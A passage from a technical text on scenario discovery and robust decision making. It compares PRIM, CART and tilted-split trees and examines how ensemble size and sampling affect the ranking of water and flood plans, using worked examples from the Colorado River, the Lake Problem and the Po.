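The town's 200 runs have an impurity of 1 − 0.2² − 0.8², or 0.32. Suppose the 100 runs with less than 650 mm of rainfall include 37 failures and the other 100 include three. Splitting at 650 mm gives groups with impurities of 0.47 and 0.06, an average of 0.26. CART then searches each group for its best split. It might split the dry group at 150 litres a day, which gives 50 runs with 35 failures and 50 runs with two.

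CART reached in two splits the box that PRIM reached in 27 peels, but it uses up the data much faster. After five even splits, each group has only about six of the 200 runs, so the tree can't test many more parameters. CART chooses its splits without input from the analyst and often breaks one failure region into several boxes, but it also describes the regions where the plan works.

### A target for renewable fuel

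In 2010 Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert published an application of PRIM to a proposal that the United States get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They ran an existing simulation of the proposal's costs and emissions 882 times, varying nine parameters, and marked the 89 runs with unacceptably high costs, a base rate of 10%. Later researchers have reused the data to test other methods. The figures below come from EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial that repeats the analysis on the original data and gets slightly different numbers from the 2010 article.

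With peels of 10%, PRIM's last box contained 45 runs, all of them failures, but it limited six parameters and had a coverage of only 51%. Bryant and Lempert chose an earlier box that limited four parameters and contained 87 runs, 67 of them failures, which gives a coverage of 75% and a density of 77%.

| Parameter | Range sampled | Range in the box | Reruns that limited it | Quasi-p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
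| Supply of cheap biomass, million tons | 450 to 1,000 | below 756 | 10 of 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Price elasticity of transport demand | −0.8 to −0.2 | above −0.42 | 10 of 10 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Biomass backstop price, dollars per ton | 90 to 200 | above 150 | 10 of 10 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Biofuel production cost, dollars per unit | 67 to 134 | above 73 | 9 of 10 | 0.16 |

The backstop price is what biomass costs once the cheap supply runs out. An elasticity of −0.42 means a 10% rise in price cuts demand by 4.2%. The target costs too much when cheap biomass is scarce, the backstop price is high, and drivers barely reduce their fuel use as prices rise.

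The last two columns test whether each limit could be due to chance. For the first, the software runs PRIM again on ten random halves of the data and counts how often it limits each parameter. PRIM limited two of the other five parameters in two reruns each and never limited the remaining three. The second check removes one limit at a time. Without the limit on production cost, the box contains 95 runs and 68 failures, a density of 72%. If that limit had no effect, 87 runs with a 72% failure rate would still include 67 or more failures 16% of the time. The tutorial therefore drops the limit, which leaves a box with three parameters, a coverage of 76% and a density of 72%.

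Both checks make the limits look better supported than they are. The p-values are only "quasi" because PRIM chose the best-looking limits by searching the same runs. Any two random halves of the ensemble share about half their runs, so they agree more than two fresh ensembles would. The reruns also record only whether PRIM limited a parameter, not where it put the limit. The checks are more useful for rejecting a weak limit, such as the one on production cost, than for confirming a strong one. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) builds the quasi-p-value check into the search by rejecting any candidate box that contains a limit with a poor value.

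Of the 787 runs outside the box, 21 are failures. PRIM found no acceptable second box because the best candidate had a density of 35%, below the required 80%. Nearly a quarter of the expensive futures therefore have no simple description.

CART divided the same 882 runs into eight boxes. Two of them together contain 83% of the failures (their coverage), and 57% of the runs in them are failures (their density). Costs stayed acceptable in all 482 runs of another box, where demand responded strongly to prices and the biofuel yield was not near its minimum. Supporters of the target might find this the most useful result. Both algorithms limited the elasticity and the backstop price, but only PRIM limited the supply of cheap biomass, which it did in every rerun, so the conditions for failure that planners see depend partly on the algorithm.

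### Failure regions with slanted edges

A box fits badly when the edge of the failure region slants, as it often will in water planning, because extra rain can make up for extra demand. Suppose the engineers scale dryness and demand from 0 to 1, and the rule fails whenever the two add up to more than 1.5. The failures then fill a triangle in one corner. A box in which both parameters are above 0.5 contains every failure, but half its runs pass. If both limits are raised to 0.75, every run in the box fails, but the box contains only half the failures. Limits of two thirds give a coverage of 78% and a density of 88%. More runs would locate the edge more precisely but would not make a box fit it better.

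One remedy, PCA-PRIM, rotates the whole parameter space once before peeling. Another uses trees with tilted splits, which test a weighted sum of parameters, such as dryness plus demand, instead of one parameter at a time. At each split, one such tree, HHCART(D), finds the main direction in which the failures vary and the main direction in which the passes vary. It uses each direction to tilt the axes, looks for the best split along the tilted axes, and keeps that split only if it beats the best ordinary one.

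ter Horst and colleagues built a set of artificial problems to test such methods fairly, because earlier comparisons had used shapes made for the occasion, often with a particular algorithm in mind. Arzamasov and Böhm had also found that various existing studies fell short of what a meaningful comparison requires. The new set has eight shapes, five in two dimensions and three in three, including a tilted rectangle, a barbell, a star and a sine wave. To imitate the blurred edges of real simulations, the software relabels some passing points near the region as failures, with a probability that falls exponentially with distance. It can also add parameters that have no effect, up to a total of thirty. The scores are coverage, density, computing time and several stand-ins for simplicity, such as the number of regions.

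They then compared three algorithms on two of the shapes, with 10,000 Latin hypercube runs for each.

| Shape | Method | Regions | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| | HHCART(D) | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| | HHCART(D), four levels | 1 | 88% | 79% |
| | HHCART(D), six levels | 3 | 83% | 83% |

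They conclude that HHCART(D) does not outperform PRIM and CART. It slightly beat PRIM on both coverage and density for the rectangle, so their conclusion rests on simplicity. The single barbell region required four inequalities, each a weighted sum of the parameters, and the version with six levels required seven. HHCART(D) also did not find the exact four slanted lines that bound the rectangle, because it makes the best split available at each step without planning ahead and tries only a few directions. A council that cared only about accuracy could reasonably draw the opposite conclusion from the same table.

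An earlier and broader test favoured tilted splits more. *Thinking Outside the Box* (ter Horst, 2025), the master's thesis behind the paper, compared six tilted-split methods with CART on all eight shapes. With three levels of splits, HHCART(D) had coverage above 90% in two dimensions, against about 80% for CART, and above 75% in three dimensions, against about 55%. However, the shapes were designed to expose the weaknesses of boxes, and real failure regions may be easier to fit with boxes. On a simulation of the European Union's energy transition with 46 uncertain parameters, HHCART(D) produced complicated rules that amounted to one-parameter limits.

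The thesis also tested the effect of irrelevant parameters. HHCART(D) kept its coverage and density as the total number of parameters rose from three to thirty, while another tilted-split method began to lose coverage at ten. The test did not include PRIM or CART, so it does not show which of the three methods would work best with the town's thirty parameters.

### Six failures in 200 runs

None of these tests used an ensemble as small as the town's. When ter Horst cut the number of runs from 10,000 to 1,000, the coverage and density of the two best tilted-split methods hardly changed, but that test had only three parameters, all of which mattered, and did not go below 1,000 runs. In the REDS tests, PRIM's boxes were less dense with 400 runs than with 1,600. In *A dependent sampling approach to Scenario Discovery*, van Droffelaar (2020) extended an earlier set of barrel-shaped regions to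 as many as fifty parameters and used between 1,000 and 30,000 runs. He argues that evenly spread samples need an unreasonable number of runs to outline a small region when there are many parameters with wide ranges. Bryant listed the link between sampling and the significance of a box as a topic for future work in 2009, and these studies still give no minimum number of runs.

The number of failures matters more than the number of runs when describing the conditions under which a plan fails. Suppose the rationing rule fails only when rainfall, upstream extraction and leakage are all in the worst 31% of their ranges. That region is 3% of the space, so 200 runs will contain about six failures from which to define it.

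PRIM goes wrong at the first peel. It can cut a slice of ten runs from either end of each parameter, so the 27 parameters that don't matter give it 54 useless slices to choose from. With only six failures in the ensemble, each of these has a 73% chance of containing none, so about 40 of them tie with the three useful slices, which are at the safe ends of the parameters that matter. PRIM's choice then depends on how the software breaks ties, which EMA Workbench lists among the details that differ between versions of PRIM. With 40 failures, only five or six useless slices would tie. Later peels are more likely to cut the right parameters, but any limits already placed on the wrong ones remain unless pasting or the analyst removes them.

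A box drawn tightly around the six failures has 100% coverage in the ensemble, no matter how many parameters it limits or how much of the true failure region it misses. Even if the engineers knew which three parameters to limit, the box would contain on average only 63% of the true region, because the outermost of six points usually falls well short of the edge. With 40 failures in the region, the average would be 93%. If the box around the six failures also limited the other 27 parameters, it would contain on average less than a thousandth of the true region.

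The usual safeguards are also weak here. Many analysts forbid boxes with fewer than 5% of the runs. For the town, that means a box must contain at least ten runs, and since only six runs failed, its density can't exceed 60%. Another safeguard is to rerun PRIM on a random half of the data, but that half would contain only about three failures, too few for a useful rerun.

It would take about 1,330 evenly spread runs to produce 40 failures in such a region, and those runs would take the town's computer 167 days. The engineers could instead count the worst 40 runs as failures, but the resulting description would then cover near-failures too. They could also add new runs around the six failures, or train a surrogate to label untried scenarios, as REDS does. Van Droffelaar used chains of runs that drift towards failures, but with fifty parameters and wide ranges a single chain found only one of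 two separate regions. Runs that concentrate on failures also inflate the density of every box unless the engineers reweight them.

Another approach is to apply PRIM many times to random selections of the parameters and combine the boxes. *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes* tried this on three published cases and found the results less prone to overfitting (describing accidents of the sample) and more reliable on new data. The method can't describe failures that didn't occur in any of the runs.

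Wide parameter ranges make the shortage of failures worse. Suppose the engineers, to be cautious, double the ranges of three parameters that matter, and the plan doesn't fail at any of the added values. The failure region then fills an eighth of its former share of the space, so an ensemble that would have had 40 failures has about five.

### Whole time paths instead of one threshold

All the methods so far begin with a yes-or-no mark on each run, so their results depend on how that mark is defined. According to *Discovering plausible energy and economic futures under global change*, a threshold on a single measure can be an obstacle when decision-makers disagree about which goals matter most. Such a threshold also discards information about how events unfold over time. If the engineers mark runs by the number of shortage days in the final year, they miss a future in which the reservoir empties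 for six years in the 2040s and then recovers. If they use the fifty-year average, that future may look the same as one in which shortages grow a little every year, although the council would respond to the two differently.

Steinmann, van der Zwet and Keijser (2024), in *Simulation-based generation and analysis of multidimensional future scenarios with time series clustering*, replace the threshold with groups of runs that follow similar paths over time. A clustering algorithm forms the groups by comparing the full course of several outcomes in every run, whereas earlier work had clustered the paths of one outcome at a time. A rule-finding algorithm then looks for the parameter ranges that lead to each group, and the researchers check whether those ranges reproduce the groups. For the town, the groups might be steady supply, a slow decline, and a collapse followed by recovery, which are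 already close to stories the mayor could tell.

Their example is a simulation of a fictional protest movement that might turn violent. People move from potential to active to retired protesters, newcomers tire faster than experienced members, and experienced members stop leaving once there are enough of them. A final-year threshold would make little sense for police planners, whose task has no end date. The researchers did not fit the simulation to any real movement, so the study shows that the method can be carried out but not that the groups match how protests develop.

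Clustering also spreads the runs more thinly. If the town's 200 runs fall into five equal groups, each has 40 runs to define its ranges. With unequal groups, a rare but disastrous one might have only six. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen point out that the boxes may also overlap heavily when analysts apply PRIM to one group at a time, so the same future would belong to two stories. They changed PRIM to use CART's impurity measure, which takes account of all the groups in a single search.

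## How far an ensemble can be cut before the ranking of plans changes

The council needs to know which of its four plans is best, and an ensemble too small to describe where any of them fails may be enough to tell. The town can run only 50 scenarios per plan, so its engineers can't check whether 500 would put the plans in a different order. Researchers with more computing time have made this comparison on other systems by ranking the same plans with large and small sets of scenarios, or with sets spread differently over the parameter space.

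### Two kinds of score

Suppose the engineers simulate two plans under five scenarios and count the shortage days in an average year. The standard allows 18 shortage days, which means full supply on 95% of days.

| Scenario | Rationing rule, days | Pipeline, days | Regret of the rule | Regret of the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
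| 4 | 17 | 21 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 60 | 24 | 36 | 0 |

Researchers call the share of scenarios in which a plan meets its target a satisficing measure. The rule meets its target in 80% of scenarios and the pipeline in 40%. The pipeline has the lower worst regret, which is the largest gap in any scenario between a plan and the best plan for that scenario. Its worst regret is 8 days, compared with 36 for the rule.

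The rule keeps its lead on satisficing if any one scenario is deleted. The regret ranking depends entirely on scenario 5, because without it the rule's worst regret is zero and the pipeline's is still 8. Analysts often use the 90th percentile of regret instead of the worst value, which makes the score less dependent on a single scenario, but a few bad scenarios still determine it.

To compare two rankings of the same plans, researchers use a correlation that the statistician Maurice Kendall proposed in 1938. They take every pair of plans, count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (*C*) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (*D*), and divide the difference by the total number of pairs:

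τ = (*C* − *D*) / (all pairs).

Identical rankings score 1 and exactly opposite rankings score −1. The town's four plans form six pairs. If the small ensemble swaps the top two plans and leaves the rest alone, five pairs agree and one does not, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Swapping the bottom two also gives 0.67, though that swap would matter much less to the council.

Kendall's tau needs an adjustment when plans have equal scores. The tau-b version divides by √(*U*₁*U*₂), where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the numbers of pairs of plans not tied in the first and second rankings. Ties matter a good deal in the results below.

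### Cutting 500 Colorado River scenarios

In the most direct test, *Subsampling and space-filling metrics to test ensemble size for robustness analysis*, Bonham, Kasprzyk and colleagues (2024) ranked 463 plans for cutting water deliveries from Lake Mead, a reservoir on the Colorado River, when the lake is low. Each plan lists the lake levels that trigger a cut and the size of each cut. They simulated every plan in monthly steps over 44 years under 500 scenarios, each of which combined a sequence of river flows with a level of demand and starting levels for Lake Mead and for Lake Powell upstream.

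The researchers scored three outcomes with both a satisficing measure and the 90th percentile of regret, which gave six rankings of the plans. They then drew 30 subsets at each size from 50 to 450 scenarios, in steps of 50, and ranked the plans again for each subset. This needed no new runs because they already had results for every plan in every scenario. The whole analysis took 11 minutes on a laptop, whereas an earlier robustness study of the river had needed two months of continuous computing.

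They chose the subsets by conditioned Latin hypercube sampling, which picks from existing scenarios instead of creating new ones. To choose 50 of the 500, the software divides each parameter's values into 50 bands, each holding 10 scenarios. Ideally, the subset would have one scenario in every band of every parameter. The software starts with 50 random scenarios and counts the bands that contain more than one. It then replaces scenarios, sometimes chosen at random and sometimes taken from the most crowded bands, to reduce that count. Because the bands follow the values in the full set, each subset has roughly the same ranges and proportions as the 500, so a change in the ranking comes from the number of scenarios or from which ones the software picked.

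A river-flow sequence is too long to divide into bands, so the researchers described each one by its average flow in the driest 20 years, the wettest 20, the driest two and the wettest two. Demand and the two starting levels brought the total to seven numbers per scenario.

They called a ranking accurate if its tau-b with the full ranking was at least 0.975. The 463 plans form 106,953 pairs, so without ties this allows about 1,340 reversed pairs. They chose this threshold by looking at plots. At 0.95, some measures tied many plans that the full set could separate. At 0.975, the ten most robust plans were the same as in the full ranking, and none was more than three places from its position there. Another study could reasonably choose a different threshold.

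The table gives the smallest subset size at which all 30 subsets passed, except that two of the satisficing results (50 and 250) each have one outlier.

| Outcome in each scenario | Target | Scenarios needed, satisficing | Scenarios needed, regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of months with Lake Mead below 1,000 feet | under 10% | 250 | 400 |
| Longest unbroken spell of shortage, in years | under 10 | 300 | 400 |
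| Largest shortage in any one year | under 1.375 million acre-feet | 50 | more than 450 |

With 350 scenarios, most subsets passed on the first two regret measures. On the regret measure for the largest shortage, only about a quarter passed even with 450 scenarios, and the correlation ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 across all sizes. Two subsets of the same size, with nearly the same ranges and proportions, could rank the plans quite differently. Bonham suggests this is probably because the measure takes an extreme twice, first the worst year within a scenario and then nearly the worst scenario in the ensemble. Bonham advises against ranking Colorado River plans on this measure alone.

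The measure that needed only 50 scenarios does little to help choose a plan. Its target is to keep cuts at or below 1.375 million acre-feet (about 1.7 billion cubic metres), the largest cut that the current rules allow. Each plan sets its own maximum cut, so any plan with a maximum of 1.375 million acre-feet or less meets the target in every scenario. Many plans therefore tie at 100%, and almost any subset of scenarios reproduces the ties. A ranking can be stable simply because the measure does not respond to the scenarios. Bonham recommends adjusting the target after seeing the results and looking at several measures together.

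The researchers learned that 300 scenarios were enough for two of the useful measures only after running all 500, so the saving applies to later analyses. There will be many of these on the Colorado, because states, tribes and water users keep proposing new plans. If a study of new plans took two months with 500 scenarios, it would take about five weeks with 300. This assumes the new plans are similar enough to the old ones for 300 scenarios to suffice.

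### Predicting accuracy from distances

Bonham and colleagues also looked for a way to judge an ensemble before running it. They scaled every parameter from 0 to 1 and built a minimum spanning tree for each subset, which joins all its scenarios with straight lines of the smallest possible total length. The average length of those lines measures how far apart neighbouring scenarios are and requires no simulation. They divided each subset's average by the average for the full 500 scenarios, so a value of 2 means that neighbours are, on average, twice as far apart as in the full set.

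For each of the six measures, they fitted a straight line relating this distance to the accuracy of the ranking. For five measures, the line explained between 77% and 91% of the variation. On the satisficing measure for low lake levels, the predicted correlation rose from about 0.94 at a distance of 2 to 0.99 at a distance of 1, so a planner who wanted a correlation of 0.975 would need a distance of roughly 1.3 or less. For the regret measure on the largest shortage, where a warning would have been most useful, the line explained only 27%.

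Much of this success may come from subset size alone, since a smaller subset has both longer lines and a worse ranking. The distance can also mislead when used to compare sets of different kinds. The tree for the five-run Latin hypercube of rainfall and water use described earlier has lines 2.24 bands long on average. If the five runs lie along the diagonal instead, the average is 1.41, and the fitted line would predict a better ranking from the worse design. The method works for subsets that conditioned Latin hypercube sampling has already spread out, and an analyst with clustered scenarios shouldn't rely on it. Bonham adds that nobody knows whether the straight-line fits hold for other rivers, or for choosing 100 scenarios from a million.

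Picking a subset is nevertheless becoming common. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes a related selection method for the federal study of the same river.

### Three ways of spreading scenarios over a lake

The Lake Mead subsets all imitated one parent set, but McPhail and colleagues varied how the scenarios were spread as well as their number. They used the Lake Problem, a standard hypothetical case in which a town earns money by letting phosphorus run into a lake that changes abruptly once it passes a tipping point. Five parameters are uncertain, including how fast the lake cleans itself. Each of the 4,611 plans sets the permitted pollution for every year of a century, and an optimiser had already selected the plans for good trade-offs between income and clean water.

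The researchers built 300 scenario sets of 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 scenarios, 18,000 scenarios in all. Some sets were spread evenly. Others formed four clusters, as happens when a study uses many climate simulations of each of four emissions pathways. The rest lay along a line from the most favourable conditions to the least, as happens when planners pair the lowest supply with the highest demand, the next lowest with the next highest, and so on.

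They scored the plans on 11 robustness measures for each of three outcomes: peak phosphorus, the share of time below the pollution threshold, and income. Changing the type of scenario set often changed a plan's robustness value by more than 10%. The clustered sets differed most from the others, because they can miss whole levels of performance that fall between clusters. Robustness values for income, which varies smoothly across the parameter space, changed less than those for the two pollution outcomes, which jump at the tipping point. The rankings mostly stayed the same, though, so the council could badly misjudge how often each plan succeeds and still choose the same one.

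The number of scenarios made little difference to the rankings, and sets of 20 agreed about as well as sets of 100. These sets are much smaller than the 250 or 300 from Lake Mead, but the studies used different standards. McPhail and colleagues describe the agreement between rankings as moderate to high and set no threshold, while Bonham and colleagues required 0.975 from nearly every subset.

Three measures of how a plan's results are distributed, such as whether they are lopsided, were exceptions and sometimes gave dissimilar rankings. So did the measure that scores each plan by its best case, when the outcome was time below the threshold. Nearly every plan reaches 100% in some favourable scenario, so nearly all of them tie. Suppose 100 plans are scored with two scenario sets, and each set gives 99% to one plan, a different one each time, and 100% to the rest. Each ranking then separates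 99 pairs of plans. The only pair that both separate is in opposite orders, so tau-b is −1/99, or about −0.01. That value indicates almost no relationship between the rankings, although the two sets give 98 plans the same score and differ by one percentage point on the other two. At Lake Mead, the same plans tied in every subset, so the correlation was high.

### Scenario neutrality

Many planning methods assume that sampling every parameter evenly and independently, over a wide enough range, takes no position on which futures are likely, so the way scenarios are generated does not affect which plan looks robust. Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues (2022) call this idea scenario neutrality in *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)*. McPhail and colleagues' evidence for it is mixed, because their rankings of plans were stable but the robustness values shifted. Two studies of rivers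 found that the rankings changed too.

In *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, Quinn and colleagues (2020) studied hundreds of water rights holders in the upper Colorado basin. They generated river conditions in four ways: evenly around the recent historical record, from climate projections, from reconstructions of the distant past, and evenly over a range wide enough to contain all the others. The ranking of users by robustness differed between the four designs, as did the parameters that mattered most. Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine, reported that the choice of design could starkly change the pattern of shortages and what was worth monitoring, and that the researchers advised planning with several competing hypotheses because nobody can tell which scenarios are the most plausible.

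Quinn and colleagues ranked water users, however, and the council wants to rank plans. A plan could remain the best for the basin as a whole even if the ranking of the users it harms changes.

Ciullo and colleagues ranked flood protection plans for about 115 km of the Po in northern Italy. They simulated once-in-500-years floods on levees built for the once-in-200-years flood. They were most concerned with uncertainty about how high the water must rise before a levee breaks at each of 52 stretches. In 2014 a levee on the Secchia, a tributary, failed in a minor flood because animals had burrowed into it, a cause that standard engineering curves for levee strength do not include.

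They compared three options: leave the levees alone, raise seven critical stretches, or strengthen the same seven so that water could pour over them without breaking them. They ran each option 4,500 times, with the breaking level at every stretch equally likely to lie anywhere from the crest to two metres below it. An option passed a run if damage to homes stayed below a threshold that is exceeded about a quarter of the time when the levees are left alone.

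They then examined how the ranking would change under a more definite belief about the levees. Instead of running the simulation again, they weighted each run by its probability density under the new belief divided by its density in the original sample. For the town, suppose the engineers have made 100 runs in the dry half of the rainfall range and 100 in the wet half, and a plan passes 60 dry runs and 90 wet ones, or 75% overall. If the dry half is three times as likely as the wet half, each dry run gets a weight of 1.5 and each wet run 0.5, and the pass rate becomes (90 + 45)/200, or 67.5%.

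Ciullo and colleagues tried 15 beliefs about the typical breaking level, ranging from 0.6 to 1.3 metres below the crest. For the five floodplain areas that flooded under existing conditions, the table shows the pass rates under the original even spread and the option that came first under the 15 beliefs.

| Area | Leave alone | Raise | Strengthen | Best option under the 15 beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
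| 1 | 74% | 80% | 100% | Strengthen, always |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 81% | Raise, always |
| 3 | 74% | 79% | 69% | Raise, always |
| 4 | 74% | 76% | 62% | Raise if levees are weak, leave alone if strong |
| 5 | 74% | 72% | 66% | Raise if levees are weak, leave alone if strong |

In areas 1 and 3, the best option came first under the even spread. In areas 4 and 5, the two leading options were only two points apart, and which one came first depended on the belief. Area 2 is the biggest problem for scenario neutrality, because strengthening led by six points under the even spread but did not come first under any of the 15 beliefs.

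Weighting makes an ensemble sparser because runs with small weights contribute little. A belief as narrow as these about one stretch of levee leaves 4,500 runs with about as much information as 2,400 equally weighted ones. Applying such beliefs independently to seven stretches leaves the equivalent of about 54 runs, and applying them to all 52 would put nearly all the weight on a handful. The reliability of the reversals depends on how many runs still carry weight, and that number falls quickly with each added stretch.

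In *Impact of Uncertainty Parameter Distribution on Robust Decision Making Outcomes*, Reis and Shortridge (2020) repeated a whole analysis under four distributions. According to Ciullo and colleagues, the parameters identified as critical, and their critical ranges, changed with the distribution.

### When the order survives

Checking whether the plans fail in the same scenarios reconciles these results. Suppose rainfall ranges from 400 to 900 mm, the town's rationing rule works above 600 mm, and a desalination plant works above 500 mm. The plant succeeds wherever the rule does and in some drier scenarios. Suppose also that the pipeline works in any weather unless the region supplying it keeps its water, which happens in the worst 30% of the range of the parameter for that region's decision.

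| Scenarios spread evenly over | Desalination | Pipeline | Rationing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 to 900 mm | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| 400 to 650 mm | 60% | 70% | 20% |

The dry set lowers the rule's score by 40 points and the plant's by 20, but the plant still ranks above the rule, and no set of scenarios could reverse their order. The pipeline and the plant swap ranks because they fail for different reasons, so their order depends on how many scenarios in the set cause each kind of failure.

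This may explain much of the stability in the Lake Problem. If one schedule permits less pollution than another in every year, it produces less phosphorus in every scenario, so the two rank the same on that outcome whichever scenarios are run. Schedules that permit more in some years and less in others can still switch ranks. The levees are more like the pipeline. Raising them on one stretch keeps water out there but can send it across the river or downstream, so raising them and leaving them alone do badly in different floods. The Colorado's users also hold water rights of different ages, and they may run short under different conditions.

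Whether a ranking holds also depends on what changes in the ensemble. Bonham and colleagues reduced the number of scenarios but kept the ranges and proportions. McPhail and colleagues kept the ranges and changed the spread. Quinn and colleagues changed the ranges. A ranking that holds with fewer scenarios may not hold over a wider drought range, and running more scenarios within the old range can't protect the town against that.

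To compare two of its own plans, the town can count the scenarios in which one meets the standard and the other misses it. Suppose the rule and the pipeline differ in 10 of the 50 scenarios, and the rule is the one that meets the standard in seven of them. If the plans were equally good and the scenarios random, the rule would do better in at least seven of the ten about 17% of the time, so the order is unsettled. If the rule did better in all ten, the chance of that result under the same assumptions would be one in 1,024. Fifty scenarios may therefore be plenty to rank one pair of plans but far too few for another.

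### The large ensemble as the answer key

Bonham and colleagues treated the ranking from all 500 scenarios as correct. That makes the test partly circular, because a larger subset shares more scenarios with the full set, and at 500 the agreement is perfect by definition. Suppose a plan succeeds in half of the whole parameter space and the scenarios are random. Its score from 450 of them typically differs by 0.7 percentage points from its score from all 500, but by 2.4 points from the true 50%. The score from all 500 typically differs from the true value by 2.2 points. Spreading the scenarios evenly would shrink these errors, but a subset could still agree with the full set and be wrong. If the full set had held 5,000 scenarios, the number needed for the demanding measures might well have been higher than 400.

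The 500 scenarios are also sparse. If each of the seven numbers that describe a scenario could be low, medium or high, there would be 2,187 combinations, and 500 scenarios would leave at least 77% of them empty. Two river-flow sequences with the same driest and wettest averages can also have their dry years in a different order. McPhail and colleagues' largest sets had 100 scenarios, and their comparison shows how well sparse sets agree with one another, but not whether any of them ranks the plans as the whole space would.

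The town could run the same kind of check on its own 50 scenarios by ranking the plans on many random halves. If the halves disagree about the best plan, the ranking is fragile. Agreement is weaker evidence that the ranking is reliable, because 50 scenarios will probably miss a failure region as small as the dam engineer's. If the leading plan fails catastrophically there and the others do not, the halves can all agree on that plan even though a regret measure that included the region could reverse the order.

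## Choosing a few scenarios that differ from one another

For some jobs even 50 scenarios are too many. The mayor can explain only three or four at a public meeting, and an optimiser that tests 100,000 plans needs 100,000 more runs for every scenario added. Choosing so few scenarios at random is risky. If a fifth of the possible futures are dry enough to matter, four random scenarios will include none of them 41% of the time. Researchers have proposed several ways to pick a few scenarios that differ from one another, but have mostly demonstrated each on a single case.

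### Combinations that contradict themselves

Planners who start with a workshop instead of a simulation usually write a table of drivers, which are uncertain parameters reduced to a few named states. Suppose the town's council lists three drivers.

| Driver | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Regional economy | grows | stagnates |
| Town population | rises | falls |
| Water taken by upstream farms | rises | falls |

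The table allows eight combinations. Morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky first applied to physical objects in the 1940s, treats each combination as a candidate scenario. The planners then check whether each pair of states can occur together. Suppose the council decides that the population can't fall while the economy grows, or rise while the economy stagnates. Each decision eliminates two combinations, which leaves four.

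Checking pairs of states takes far less work than checking full combinations. Thirty drivers with two states each have 1,740 pairs of states but 1.07 billion combinations. However, ruling out one pair removes only a quarter of the combinations, so ruling out ten pairs that share no drivers would still leave about 60 million.

Cross-impact balance, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, takes account of how drivers influence one another. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, say it scores every combination using analysts' estimates of these influences and keeps only the consistent ones. Suppose the council's experts agree on the following influences. A positive number favours growth or a rise, and the opposite state of the influencing driver has an equally strong effect in the other direction.

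| If this happens | Push on the economy | Push on population | Push on farm water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy grows | | +2 | +2 |
| Population rises | +1 | | −1 |
| Farm water rises | 0 | 0 | |

A growing economy raises demand for food, so farms pump more water (+2). A rising population turns some fields into housing, so farms pump less (−1). When both happen, the total push on farm water is 2 − 1 = +1, towards a rise, so a combination in which farm water falls contradicts itself. The same check on all eight combinations leaves two, one in which all three drivers rise and one in which all three fall. The pairwise check left four because it didn't add up the influences on each driver.

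The result can depend heavily on a single estimate. If the experts changed the −1 to −3, both surviving combinations would fail the check, and two others would replace them, in which farm water moves in the opposite direction to the economy and the population. Both methods also remove whatever the experts find contradictory today. For example, the council has ruled out a future in which the town's economy stagnates but its population rises because retired people move there, which would leave the water utility with more demand and less money.

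### Picking four from a map

Vetoing a pair of states eliminates every combination that contains it, however well the other states fit together. Seeve (2018) objects to this in *A Structured Method for Identifying and Visualizing Scenarios*, a master's thesis at Aalto University in Finland, and uses average ratings instead. Experts rate each pair of states from −3 (very unlikely to occur together) to 3 (one brings about the other), and a combination's score is the mean rating of all its pairs. In an example with three drivers and 36 combinations, vetoing every pair rated −3 would remove eight combinations, while averaging keeps them but ranks them low.

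The full example describes the market facing a Finnish electricity retailer. It has six drivers, such as the electricity price and the share of customers who change supplier each year, and 1,728 combinations. Software scores them all and keeps the best tenth, or 172. It can score large tables quickly because the same few ratings recur in a regular pattern. Ten drivers with four states each give over a million combinations but only 720 ratings. But the software still has to score every combination, which would take nearly three years for thirty drivers with three states each if it processed a billion ratings a second.

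Seeve then uses a statistical technique called multiple correspondence analysis to plot the 172 combinations on a flat map. Combinations that share few states tend to lie far apart, and a difference in a rare state counts for more. The technique compares states only by whether they are the same. Seeve points out that some earlier methods subtracted the code numbers given to the states, so the order in which the states were listed affected which scenarios counted as different.

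The user picks a few points that are far apart on the map, then looks for another that adds states not yet used. The map shows only about 32% of the variation among the 172 combinations, so neighbouring points can still be quite different, and the user has to check the states of each combination directly. The four scenarios in the example include every state of every driver at least once, and no two share more than one state.

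One of the four scenarios combines high electricity prices with few customers changing supplier, a pair rated −2 (moderately unlikely). It stayed in the set because its other pairs fit well. Whether that is desirable may depend on whether the planner wants consistent scenarios or surprising ones.

A consultancy used the software in 2017 and 2018 with Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization, a network of public bodies and companies. Over four workshops and several other meetings, participants developed scenarios for 2030 from ten drivers with four states each. Seeve cites their positive feedback in support of the method. The feedback suggests they found it usable, but they had no other set of scenarios to compare theirs with.

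### Scenarios that differ and cause trouble

Scenarios with different inputs may have similar results, so all four of the town's scenarios could leave the reservoir comfortably full. The engineers could instead choose from the runs in which the plan fails, such as those inside a box found by PRIM, but the four worst runs might all be versions of the same drought.

Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016), in *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, searched for a small set of scenarios that both exposes a plan's weaknesses and spans a wide range of futures. They applied this approach to climate-resilient infrastructure in three African river basins, the Volta, the Orange and the Zambezi, and added the selection criteria one at a time to see how each changed the choice. They concluded that combining vulnerability and diversity can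 make scenario selection systematic and transparent, and planners in the three basins could explain why each scenario was in the set. The study does not establish that the scenarios led to better infrastructure.

A search for diversity needs a number to maximise. Eker and Kwakkel (2017), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, give the measure that they took from Carlsen and colleagues:

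diversity = (1 − *w*) × smallest distance + *w* × average distance,

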